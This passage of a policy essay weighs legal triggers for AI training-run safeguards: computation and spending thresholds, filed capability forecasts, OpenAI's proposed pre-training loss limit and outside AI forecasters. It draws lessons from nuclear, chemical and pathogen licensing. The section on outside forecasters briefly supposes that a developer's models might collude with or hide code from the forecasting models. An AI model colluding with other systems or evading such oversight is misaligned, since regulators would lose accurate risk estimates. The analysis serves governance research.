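Existing laws mostly use planned computation as the trigger because developers have to budget for it anyway. Heim and Koessler add that such a trigger is hard to evade, since a developer that uses less computation with the same algorithms gets a weaker model. A cloud provider can also confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. They suggest tying precautions to the planned amount of computation, for example by requiring strong cybersecurity for the largest runs.

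The main objection is that the usual count of training computation leaves out more and more of what makes a model capable. Epoch AI gives the example of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early and very small case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. At that ratio, the student of a 10^26-operation teacher would need 3×10^24 operations, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. Rules typically ignore the computation that went into the teacher and into the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Some also ignore the computation that went into training data written by other models.

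Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that laws count only the computation used in pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. That advice now looks weaker, because Epoch AI expects that reasoning training could soon take up most of the computation used to train frontier models.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the computation trigger as a way to choose which models to test. The law would then restrict only the models that proved dangerous. Testing every new model would burden startups, and some other triggers, such as the number of users, can't be measured until after release.

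This is a good defence of using computation to select models for testing, but it doesn't solve the timing problem. The second stage comes too late to protect the weights during training, so a law that relies on computation alone must require that protection for every large run or for none. Heim and Koessler argue that computation alone should not determine which safeguards apply. They prefer light duties when the measure is crude, which favours requiring notification and test preparation over requiring an isolated data centre.

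### Duties on the company

A law can avoid classifying models by regulating the companies that make them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a law would cover the hypothetical developer before its January run, whatever the developer expected the model to do, because the only prediction involved is how much the developer will spend.

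A company trigger also covers dangers that don't belong to any single model. A company might leak a powerful algorithm or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might have a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that contains it, which could be dangerous together. The trigger also avoids disputes about how to count computation, such as whether to count both a failed stretch of training and its rerun from an earlier checkpoint.

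A company trigger can't distinguish a training run that will produce a dangerous model from a routine one. If the law requires the strictest security for everything a large company trains, the company has to pay for protection that many of its models don't need. Requiring that security only for dangerous models would take a second trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal faces the same problem. They suggest that companies might report at regular intervals and also disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, but a company would have to forecast the gain to know whether to disclose the decision.

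Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider two ways dangerous work could escape the law. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one. More seriously, dangerous abilities could spread to cheap models made by companies far below the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that, but argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

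### A filed capability forecast

A more precise law would require the developer to file a capability forecast before the training run, and would impose duties on the developer if the forecast reached a set level. No law does this yet, though the exemption in early drafts of California's SB 1047 came close.

In the hypothetical timeline, the developer would file in December. The filing would name the test and the threshold, and state how much computation and which tools a user could apply to each task. It would also give the expected score, the likely error, and the date when the model might cross the threshold. The developer would attach its proxy runs and method so that a regulator could repeat the calculation.

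The forecast date matters because some safeguards take longer to put in place than others. If a model is forecast to cross the threshold in mid-June, work on a safeguard that takes six months has to start immediately, but work on one that takes a month can start in mid-May. Lawmakers can't schedule duties this way with any of the other triggers unless they add a forecast. A developer that has good reason to expect a harmless model can also avoid these duties by filing a forecast.

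Ball and Ramakrishnan object that any trigger that refers directly to dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for them, at a time when the public depends on developers to find them. A law could remove most of that incentive by requiring a forecast from every developer above a certain level of computation or spending, and presuming that the model will cross the capability threshold if the developer files nothing credible. Developers could still understate a model's capabilities in their forecasts, and only checks and penalties would discourage that.

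Another objection is that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training and may be indeterminate until training ends, or even afterwards. This is a good reason to ask developers for a probability, which they can state honestly even when they are too uncertain to answer yes or no. Legislators would then have to decide how high a probability triggers the law.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on pre-training loss

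Loss is the quantity that developers forecast best. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to compare models across the industry by log-perplexity (another name for loss) and to agree limits based on it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI released figures for 13 base models, all measured on the same held-out data from its own codebase.

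| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50 to 51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

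The probabilities in the middle column follow from the scores if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The industry would then set the next limit. He also wants developers to agree how to evaluate models that score 0.68 to 0.7, and to have critics attack the safety cases for those models by the time anyone first uses them. OpenAI says in a separate statement that perplexity should be used alongside other evaluations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit and no date.

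Loss has a rare advantage as a legal trigger because a developer can forecast it before the run and then easily measure it at every checkpoint. If the loss falls faster than expected, the developer can stop the run before the loss reaches the limit. The forecast would have to be very accurate, though. Even the Delphi team, whose best forecast was within 0.2%, had an average error of 0.018 on another collection of texts, which is nearly the full width of Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.7 range.

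Developers may also have little time to prepare. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, but thinks AI could conceivably bring a burst of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. According to the newsletter thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. The newsletter's author doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI concedes that it held out only a small amount of data.

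Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his own measure:

- Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pre-training. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger leaps in ability.

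The comparison problem is probably the easiest to fix. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. The second model would appear to have passed Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.7 range without being any better.

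OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring the loss per byte of text, which does not depend on how a model divides the text into tokens. Microsoft has also shown that companies can compare models directly when they cooperate. thezvi quotes Microsoft's score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, measured on OpenAI's data with the same division into tokens. That is close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

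Progress outside pre-training is a much more serious problem. As thezvi observes, OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from post-training and reasoning, so a law that relied on loss alone would have treated them as almost the same.

Whoever sets a loss limit must still predict which abilities are likely to appear at which loss, and Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted the loss at which the known abilities would appear.

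*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could game the measure. A model trained to give the letter Z zero probability would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to inspect the training code and data, and perhaps retrain a copy of the model to bring out hidden abilities. Even without gaming, it may become unclear whether the measure still applies, for example if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once.

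They also worry that researchers at a company that has reached the limit would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Capability could then jump if the limit were relaxed or a company broke it, and a thief could use the discoveries straight away. Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, and prefers limits on computation. Larsen and colleagues still think OpenAI's proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party adjudicated it, because it would buy time and could be amended later.

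A law could use the same number more modestly, as the threshold for requiring stronger security. A developer that had built the security could continue training, so it would have less reason to hold back algorithms and somewhat less reason to disguise its score.

### Outside forecasters

A developer has a reason to forecast low if its own forecast decides whether it must pay for safeguards. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) instead proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasting models, built by different organisations. The models would have read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would separately estimate the probability of certain disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current and planned research went ahead.

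If the combined estimate exceeded a set level, the natural response would be to pause frontier development while human auditors investigated. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period. Large developers would also need authorisation for any training run whose forecast risk exceeded a set level.

The questions would have to be as exact as the terms of a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, forecasters suppose that OpenAI makes a future GPT-7 generally available before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. They estimate the chance that an incident to which GPT-7 substantially contributed kills at least a million people by June 2029. A developer could lower that estimate by improving its safeguards, which would have no effect on a trigger based on computation or loss.

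Language models may not be good enough forecasters yet. In Abaluck's analysis of a public forecasting contest, the best models did about as well as the median member of the public and worse than "superforecasters", people with proven records. He would therefore add regular forecasts by superforecasters until the models matched them. The contest did not give anyone access to a company's secrets, so it doesn't show how much that would help.

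Disasters are also too rare to show who forecasts them well. The contest measures error as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't. If no disaster occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% have errors of 0.0001 and 0.000001, which are almost indistinguishable even though the first forecast puts the risk ten times higher. Abaluck proposes testing the forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and how much a new model can speed up the training of an older one. Skill at forecasting these might not carry over to pandemics.

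A system that can read every developer's research notes would be a target for spies. Abaluck proposes running it without outbound network access and releasing only the probabilities, with sealed explanations for the regulator. The developer's models might also collude with the forecasting models or hide code from them. He would not tell developers which forecasting models are used, but he doubts that anyone can prevent such evasion entirely.

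### How probable is probable enough?

Abaluck calls for immediate action if the risk of extinction within a year exceeds 10%, but leaves the choice of thresholds to later work. A law that relied on a filed capability forecast would also need a numerical threshold.

Take a new invented test with a legal threshold of 70%. The developer forecasts a score of 60%, and its past errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of crossing is

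P = 1 − Φ((*T* − *F*)/*s*) = 1 − Φ((70 − 60)/8) ≈ 11%

where *T* is the threshold, *F* the forecast, *s* the standard deviation, and Φ(*z*) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Whether the developer has any duty then depends on the wording of the law. The last three columns show the lowest forecast score that would trigger the duty at each of three error sizes.

| Standard of proof | Result for the 11% chance | Error of 4 points | Error of 8 points | Error of 16 points |
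|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | No duty | Above 70% | Above 70% | Above 70% |
| At least 10% | Duty applies | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| Cannot be ruled out, read as at least 1% | Duty applies | 61% | 51% | 33% |

"More likely than not" is the usual standard in civil lawsuits. Here it would leave no safety margin for the forecast's uncertainty. About 11 of every 100 models with this forecast would cross the threshold with no duty to protect them.

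A legal test of "cannot be ruled out" would resemble the one Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. Read literally, it would cover every model, because a bell curve of predicted capability never reaches zero, so the law would have to set a minimum probability. If that minimum were 1%, whether the law covered a model would also depend on how often forecasts are wrong by a very large amount, and nobody has enough past forecasts to know that.

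The 10% standard only just covers the developer in the example. If the developer claimed a standard deviation of 7.5 points instead of 8, the chance would fall to 9% and it would have no duty. A regulator that used this standard would therefore have to set the standard deviation from the record of past forecasts instead of accepting the developer's figure.

The right standard depends on what the duty costs and what it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that the model crosses, *c* the cost of the duty, *H* the expected harm from a model that crosses without the safeguard, and *h* the part of that harm the safeguard would avert. Without the duty, the expected loss is *p*·*H*. With it, the loss is *c* + *p*·(*H* − *h*). The two are equal when *p*·*h* = *c*, so the break-even probability is

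*p** = *c*/*h*

The duty is worth imposing when the forecast chance is higher than this. The figures below are invented.

| Duty | Cost | Harm averted if the model crosses | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare dangerous-capability tests | $2 million | $200 million | 1% |
| Strict security for the weights | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% |
| Postpone the run by six months | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | 75% |

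A law can set different standards of proof for different duties. If a model has an 11% chance of crossing the capability threshold, the developer should prepare the tests and secure the weights, but it should not have to postpone the training run. The law could require light preparations of every developer above a computation or spending threshold, without a forecast, and require a higher probability for more burdensome duties.

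The formula also shows the ratio of cost to averted harm that each standard implies. "More likely than not" is right only for a duty that costs half as much as the harm it averts. If strict security averted $10 billion of harm instead of $1 billion, its break-even probability would be 1%, and "cannot be ruled out" would be the better standard. Nobody can estimate the harm from a stolen model to within a factor of ten. But a lawmaker who writes "at least 10%" into a security rule is assuming that the security averts harm worth ten times its cost, and critics can challenge that figure.

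## How do other fields license what cannot yet be tested?

For decades, regulators in other fields have had to make decisions before they have test results. Nobody can test a nuclear reactor before building it, or a new strain of virus before making it. A company could test a new chemical before mass production, but American law often lets it skip the tests. In all three fields, US officials rely on predictions instead, and their experience shows what can go wrong.

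### Permission to build a reactor

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company first applies for a construction permit for a nuclear reactor. Once it has built the reactor, it applies for a licence to operate it.

The company supports its first application with a preliminary safety analysis report, which has roughly the same purpose as the safety cases OpenAI has proposed for training runs. Under Part 53, a recent set of rules for commercial reactors, the report describes the planned facility and its operating limits and gives a first analysis of its safety systems. The regulator needs only enough detail to resolve the questions it must settle before construction, according to the eCFR's *Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information*. The company can leave other design details for its final report if waiting is reasonable, as CustomsMobile's *Issuance of construction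 permits* sets out.

A construction permit does not guarantee a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cannot license a reactor until it has the final report and has found that the final design gives "reasonable assurance" of public safety (FindLaw's *Issuance of construction permits*). At both steps the company predicts how safe the reactor will be and the NRC reviews that prediction, but only the second review covers a finished design.

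### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor about 35 miles from Detroit. Fast breeders, then a fairly new type of reactor, produce more nuclear fuel than they use. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, granted a provisional construction permit that August, although its safety advisers had been noncommittal about whether the reactor would be safe to run.

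Three labour unions challenged the permit, but the Commission let it stand after long hearings. It admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. It expected research to answer that question before the reactor started.

The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The justices had to decide whether the Commission must be as sure of a reactor's safety when it permits construction as when it permits operation. An appeals court had ruled that it must, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that, to permit construction, the Commission needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate safely at that site, and that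 it could leave the definitive finding until it decided whether to permit operation.

Brennan gave practical reasons. Reactor technology was changing fast, and engineers might solve a problem during construction that had seemed insoluble at the start. The company was building at its own risk, and the law barred the Commission from considering its investment when it ruled on the licence. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

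Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought a safety decision after construction would come too late. "When millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant," he wrote. He added that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Senator Humphrey had raised the same concern when Congress debated the Act in 1954.

The reactor, Fermi 1, began operating in 1963. On 5 October 1966, a loose piece of zirconium blocked about 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, and both partly melted. Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, notes that the piece had been in the reactor only since 1959, three years after the permit. It was there for safety, because engineers had added cone-shaped guides below the core, partly to spread out any molten fuel, and covered them with zirconium to protect them from heat (*50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit’*,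 Los Angeles Times, 2016). The accident injured nobody, and no elevated radiation escaped from the plant. Michigan News Source reports that the reactor stood idle for nearly four years, then ran until 1972.

The accident does not settle the argument between Brennan and Douglas. The 1956 permit could hardly have dealt with a part that engineers added late in the design. But the part was in place well before the reactor started, so reviewers of the finished reactor could have caught it but did not. The Commission had predicted broadly that a reactor of this type could run there without undue risk to the public, and that prediction arguably held.

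The case shows the limits of approving a general type. A developer could likewise get permission for a training run and then change the data for the last fifth of pre-training, a change NVIDIA makes by design. A training permit would have to require developers to report such changes, or the regulator would have approved a different model from the one the developer trained.

### Shoreham

The hardest test of Douglas's warning about momentum was the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York. A local utility planned the plant in 1965 and finished it in 1983 or 1984 (accounts differ). LIPA, the public authority that later took it over, puts the original estimate at $65 million and the final cost at nearly $5.5 billion, about 85 times as much.

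In 1983, the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that residents could not be safely evacuated in an accident at the plant, according to Newsday. NRC rules required state and local governments to take part in an evacuation plan, but both refused. The NRC allowed the utility to test the reactor at low power from 1985, but withheld a full licence.

The NRC then dropped the rule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. In 1989 it voted 4 to 0 to grant Shoreham a full-power licence, accepting an emergency plan written by a utility for the first time (Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*). Six weeks before the vote, the utility had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar so that the state could close it. Shoreham never ran commercially. Decommissioning cost an estimated $1 billion more, according to the Union of Concerned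 Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, and the utility's customers paid most of the plant's cost.

The NRC's conduct looks much like what Douglas predicted, since it changed its rule after the money was spent and then approved the plant. But it also had another motive, because the old rule let local officials block any plant by refusing to take part in planning. The investment did not save Shoreham, because the state was outside the licensing process and had its own reasons to close the plant. Richard Kessel, who chaired the public authority, told the Long Island Press that the plant would have operated commercially without the state's deal. The project's momentum was probably strong enough to sway the regulator, but the state had no stake in the earlier approval and stopped the plant anyway.

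The waste was also avoidable. Long Island's geography was the same in 1965 as in 1983, so officials could have decided whether evacuation was feasible before construction began. A regulator that has to decide in two steps should use the first to settle everything that doesn't depend on the finished product. For a training run, that includes whether the developer can protect the weights, whether its computing cluster is properly isolated, and whether testers have their tests ready.

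### One licence with agreed tests

In 1989, the year of the Shoreham licence, the NRC created an alternative to the two-step process. Its *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989) lets a company get a site approved before choosing a reactor, use a standard design the NRC has already certified, and apply for one licence to build and operate the plant.

A combined licence for a nuclear reactor lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must perform, and the result required for each. Before the reactor starts, the NRC checks that it meets these acceptance criteria. After construction, opponents can demand a hearing only on narrow grounds, essentially that the reactor does not meet the criteria, and they can't reopen the debate over the design. The NRC's final rule restricted these hearings more tightly than its first proposal did.

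The arrangement reduces flexibility because nobody can change a certified design while the certificate is in force unless the change is necessary for compliance or adequate protection. The NRC acknowledged that this would prevent some safety improvements unless a particular plant got an exemption. The process is also slow. Congress has set a 25-month deadline for the NRC's final decision on certain applications, according to a statutory note reproduced by CounselStack.

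A combined licence for AI would appeal to developers. In the hypothetical timeline, a regulator would approve the run in December and set the tests and pass marks at the same time. If the model passed in September, the developer could release it, and the regulator could not raise a new objection. The developer's investment would also have less influence on the regulator, who would have set the pass marks before the developer spent most of the money.

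This approach is difficult because somebody has to write a complete list of tests for a model whose abilities nobody knows. METR's tasks went out of date within months, so tests chosen in December could easily be useless by September. The approach suits security and containment better, because a regulator can specify in advance that a team of hired attackers must fail to copy the weights, and that requirement will still make sense when the model is finished.

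### New chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 relies on prediction for a different reason. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts to manufacture a new chemical. It must submit any test results it already has, but the Act does not generally require it to run tests first. Notices therefore often contain no toxicity data.

EPA scientists estimate the missing data from the chemical's molecular structure. They assume that it will behave much like similar chemicals that have already been tested. They also use statistical models that relate molecular features to properties such as toxicity to fish. Because the government makes the prediction, a company gains less by being optimistic, though it still decides what information goes into the notice.

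The EPA has also checked its predictions, which no AI regulator has yet had the chance to do. European law required companies to run a basic set of tests before selling a new chemical. In a joint project published in 1994, the EPA and the European Commission compared these test results with predictions based on chemical structure for more than 100 chemicals. The predictions were much more accurate for some properties than for others. The accuracy of AI forecasts also varies with the ability being predicted, so a regulator would need a separate record of forecast accuracy for each dangerous ability.

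Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act, a company could start producing a new chemical if the EPA took no action during the review period. In 2016, Congress amended the Act to require the EPA to reach a decision on every new chemical. If the EPA lacks the information for a reasoned judgement, it must issue an order that restricts the chemical as far as necessary to protect people and the environment. The order can limit how much the company makes, or require a test once production reaches a certain volume. A company that later obtains evidence of a substantial risk must report it.

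Lawmakers could copy this default for developers that file no credible capability forecast.

The production limits resemble testing a model at each increase in computation, but they are a poorer analogy because more training changes the model, while more production only exposes more people to the same chemical. A tonne of the chemical is as toxic per gram as the first laboratory sample, so a chemist who wants better evidence can always test the sample. A developer that tests a proxy run, however, learns about a different, weaker model.

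### Experiments on pathogens

Some biologists alter viruses and bacteria to learn how diseases spread or to design vaccines, and their experiments can produce something more dangerous than the natural organism. US policymakers have tried to identify such experiments before they start. They have been most concerned about research that scientists can "reasonably anticipate" will create strains that spread more easily or kill more often, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025) explains.

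A policy issued in 2024 used that phrase as its trigger, and one category combined it with a list of more than 80 agents and toxins. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump issued an executive order calling for its replacement, according to the dates in the University of Georgia's *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*. The order also suspended federally funded research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous.

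The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It drops the list and applies to any biological agent. It names seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment. Federal agencies may not fund research that aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of these outcomes if the result could seriously harm society. They can fund research that merely has the potential for such an outcome only after an independent government panel confirms that it is not in the prohibited class.

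Under the policy, an experiment has "potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They don't need high confidence, but an outcome that is technically possible yet highly unlikely does not count. The policy gives no figure, so one careful institution could read the phrase as 10% and another as 1%.

The lead scientist first predicts whether the work will qualify and must sign that prediction before applying for money. If the work might qualify, a committee at the scientist's institution helps analyse the risks and benefits. The government panel then reviews the full assessment, ideally within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work does not qualify. The evidence at every stage is mainly expert judgement about an experiment that has not yet been done.

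The policy is most useful as a model for what happens after approval. Scientists must keep reassessing their work, and if it may meet the prohibited definition, they must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The original prediction is therefore provisional, and the scientists doing the work are responsible for noticing if it was wrong.

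This policy is too new to show which dangers it misses, but the suspensions that preceded it suggest that a rule based on a vague forecast can stop too much research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the same report, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the new policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. Mondaq's law-firm summary, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, advises institutions to prepare defensible procedures for distinguishing a substantial risk from a merely potential one.

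The policy controls federal money, so the government would need new legislation to stop privately funded work. It also still generally allows research done entirely on a computer, including the design of new agents. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will instead set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

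In early December 2026, the gain-of-function policy is still being phased in. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the date it would take effect. That matches a 120-day deadline for agencies to issue guidance, but another passage of the policy allows them 180 days. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until both the guidance and the review system are in place.

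### How far the comparison holds

AI training is most like these fields in that someone has to commit to a project on incomplete evidence and will learn more as it proceeds. However, the danger begins at a different point in AI training than in these fields.

| Project | Who predicts | Main evidence | When the danger begins | Next formal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, two-step licence | Company, reviewed by regulator | Preliminary design | When the reactor starts | Full safety review before that |
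| Reactor, combined licence | Company, reviewed by regulator | Detailed or certified design | When the reactor starts | Agreed tests before that |
| New chemical | The EPA | Structure and similar chemicals | When people are exposed | Tests or reports required later |
| Pathogen experiment | Scientist, institution, then government panel | Expert judgement | During the experiment | Continuous, with a duty to stop |
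| Frontier model | Developer, if anyone | Proxy runs and earlier models | During training | Depends on the developer or the law |

The NRC can leave its final decision until construction ends because the reactor has no fuel before then and poses little danger to the public. If an AI law copied the two steps literally and put the second at release, the second step would come too late to protect the model during training. The gradual increase in power that Brennan described is a better precedent. A developer would need approval to pass each alarm level during training, and the regulator would look at the latest checkpoint each time.

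Reactor engineers can also rely on a mature theory. They can calculate how much heat a core will produce and how much coolant is needed to remove it. The loose part that caused the Fermi 1 accident was a surprise, but the physics was well understood. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* recounts how calculations and laboratory experiments later established how much of the coolant flow the part had blocked. AI developers have no equally reliable theory for predicting dangerous abilities from a model's loss. A finding that a model "of the general type proposed" will be safe therefore means little when the new model is a large jump from the last one.

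Speed is another reason not to copy the nuclear procedure. Shoreham took almost two decades, so a two-year review would have been a small part of that time, but the hypothetical training process takes eight months. At the median gap of 49 days between frontier releases in 2026, a leading developer would release about 15 models during a 25-month review, and nearly two during even the pathogen panel's 90 days. To keep up, a regulator would have to approve the developer's security and testing arrangements once for several runs, much as the NRC certifies a standard design, and then review only what is new about each run.

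Short projects weaken Douglas's objection. A developer has far less money invested in one training run than the utility had in Shoreham, and a refusal need not waste all of it, because the developer can keep training the base model, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the option of further training also gives the developer a reason to keep the weights, so refusing a release doesn't remove the danger.

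AI models differ from reactors most in how easily they can be copied. Nobody can steal a power station, and a second one costs about as much as the first, but someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole product for almost nothing. Chemicals fall in between, because a rival who learns the recipe still has to manufacture every tonne.

Pathogens are the closest match, because a tiny sample can grow into an unlimited supply and the danger appears in the middle of the work. These similarities are a good reason to borrow the duty to stop when a result is worse than expected, despite the vague wording around it. The duty would work less well in a data centre than in a laboratory, because a scientist may notice an unexpected change in the organism under study, whereas a developer will notice a new ability only if it tests a checkpoint for that ability. A laboratory can destroy a dangerous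 strain it made by accident, and a developer can delete a model, but either step removes the danger only if nobody has already taken a copy.

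## How can developers be held to their forecasts?

Suppose strict security costs $100 million, and the law requires it for any model whose developer forecasts at least a 10% chance of crossing a capability threshold. A developer that privately puts the chance at 30% can save the $100 million by reporting 5%. The developer also holds nearly all the evidence, including the proxy runs, the training recipe and the staff who understand them. If the model then crosses the threshold, the developer can say that events with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

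American regulators have dealt with company forecasts of profits and air pollution for decades. Their experience suggests judging a forecast mainly by how the company made it, because whether a forecast comes true doesn't reliably show how carefully it was made.

### What the forecast must contain

A regulator can hold a developer to a claim only if the claim is precise enough to be proven wrong. The table shows an invented filing for the hypothetical January run.

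| Item | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Named ability and test | Solves more than 60% of version 3 of a set of cyberattack exercises, with up to 100 attempts at each | Switching to a test on which the model does worse |
| Probabilities | 30% chance of crossing; 80% chance of a score between 33% and 71% | Vague wording that fits any result |
| Method | Two-step forecast from loss to score, with the code | Calculations that nobody can repeat |
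| Proxy results | Every proxy run, including those left out of the fit | Choosing the runs that give the lowest forecast |
| Assumptions | Post-training adds as much as five times the computation | Hiding the reason for a low figure |
| Dates | Filed 15 December; crossing most likely in June or July | Revising the forecast once results come in |

The filing should also include the full range of curves that fit the data almost as well as the best one. Otherwise, the developer could pick the lowest of them and still truthfully say that it fits the data.

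The version of the test matters because benchmarks change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but became an audit of the available evidence. It found that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale, that testing procedures changed, and that many results came from a few sources. A filing therefore has to specify the testing procedure as well as the pass mark.

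Researchers have already made forecasts this strict about a much simpler ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when a small language model will form induction heads, internal mechanisms that help it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The forecasts rely on a warning sign that appears inside the model during training. The researchers fixed their forecasting rule, then tested it once on ten new runs of a wider model. All ten results fell within the predicted ranges. The rule also raised no false alarms in 18 runs in which the researchers had blocked the ability.

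The numbers are small, so even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a method that works only about three-quarters of the time. The ability tested is also harmless, and the forecast can be made only after a training run has started. But the experiment shows that a forecaster can commit to a rule, include cases where nothing should happen, and accept the result of a single test.

### Declaring the assumptions

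Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety evaluations and justify them to outside experts. They list seven for forecasts about future models:

- The developer has considered every relevant way in which the next models could cause harm.
- Its tests are a good measure of the precursor abilities it is watching for.
- The dangerous ability cannot appear without those precursors.
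- Testers have brought out the precursors fully.
- A model needs enough extra computation to get from the precursors to the dangerous ability that testers will notice the precursors first.
- The developer is tracking everything that could make the next model more capable, including better data and algorithms.
- Its forecasts are accurate enough to rely on.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions properly. They are most hopeful about tracking what goes into a model, if developers report it honestly. They also think developers may eventually be able to justify some assumptions about misuse by people, but they see no way yet to justify assumptions about a model that acts by itself and finds methods nobody considered.

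They would halt development if the justifications were inadequate. Given their own assessment, a regulator that applied this rule strictly would probably stop most frontier training now. A lawmaker who doesn't want that could still require the declarations and respond to a weak assumption with a wider safety margin. For example, if a developer assumes a fivefold gain from post-training, the regulator can repeat the calculation with Epoch AI's central estimate of a tenfold gain. If a forecast proves wrong, the regulator can also use the declarations to see which assumption was wrong and whether the developer had any reason to believe it.

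### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score is the squared error used in the forecasting contest that Abaluck analysed, here with an outcome of 1 for a crossing and 0 for none. Lower is better. A developer that believes the chance is *p* but reports *r* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

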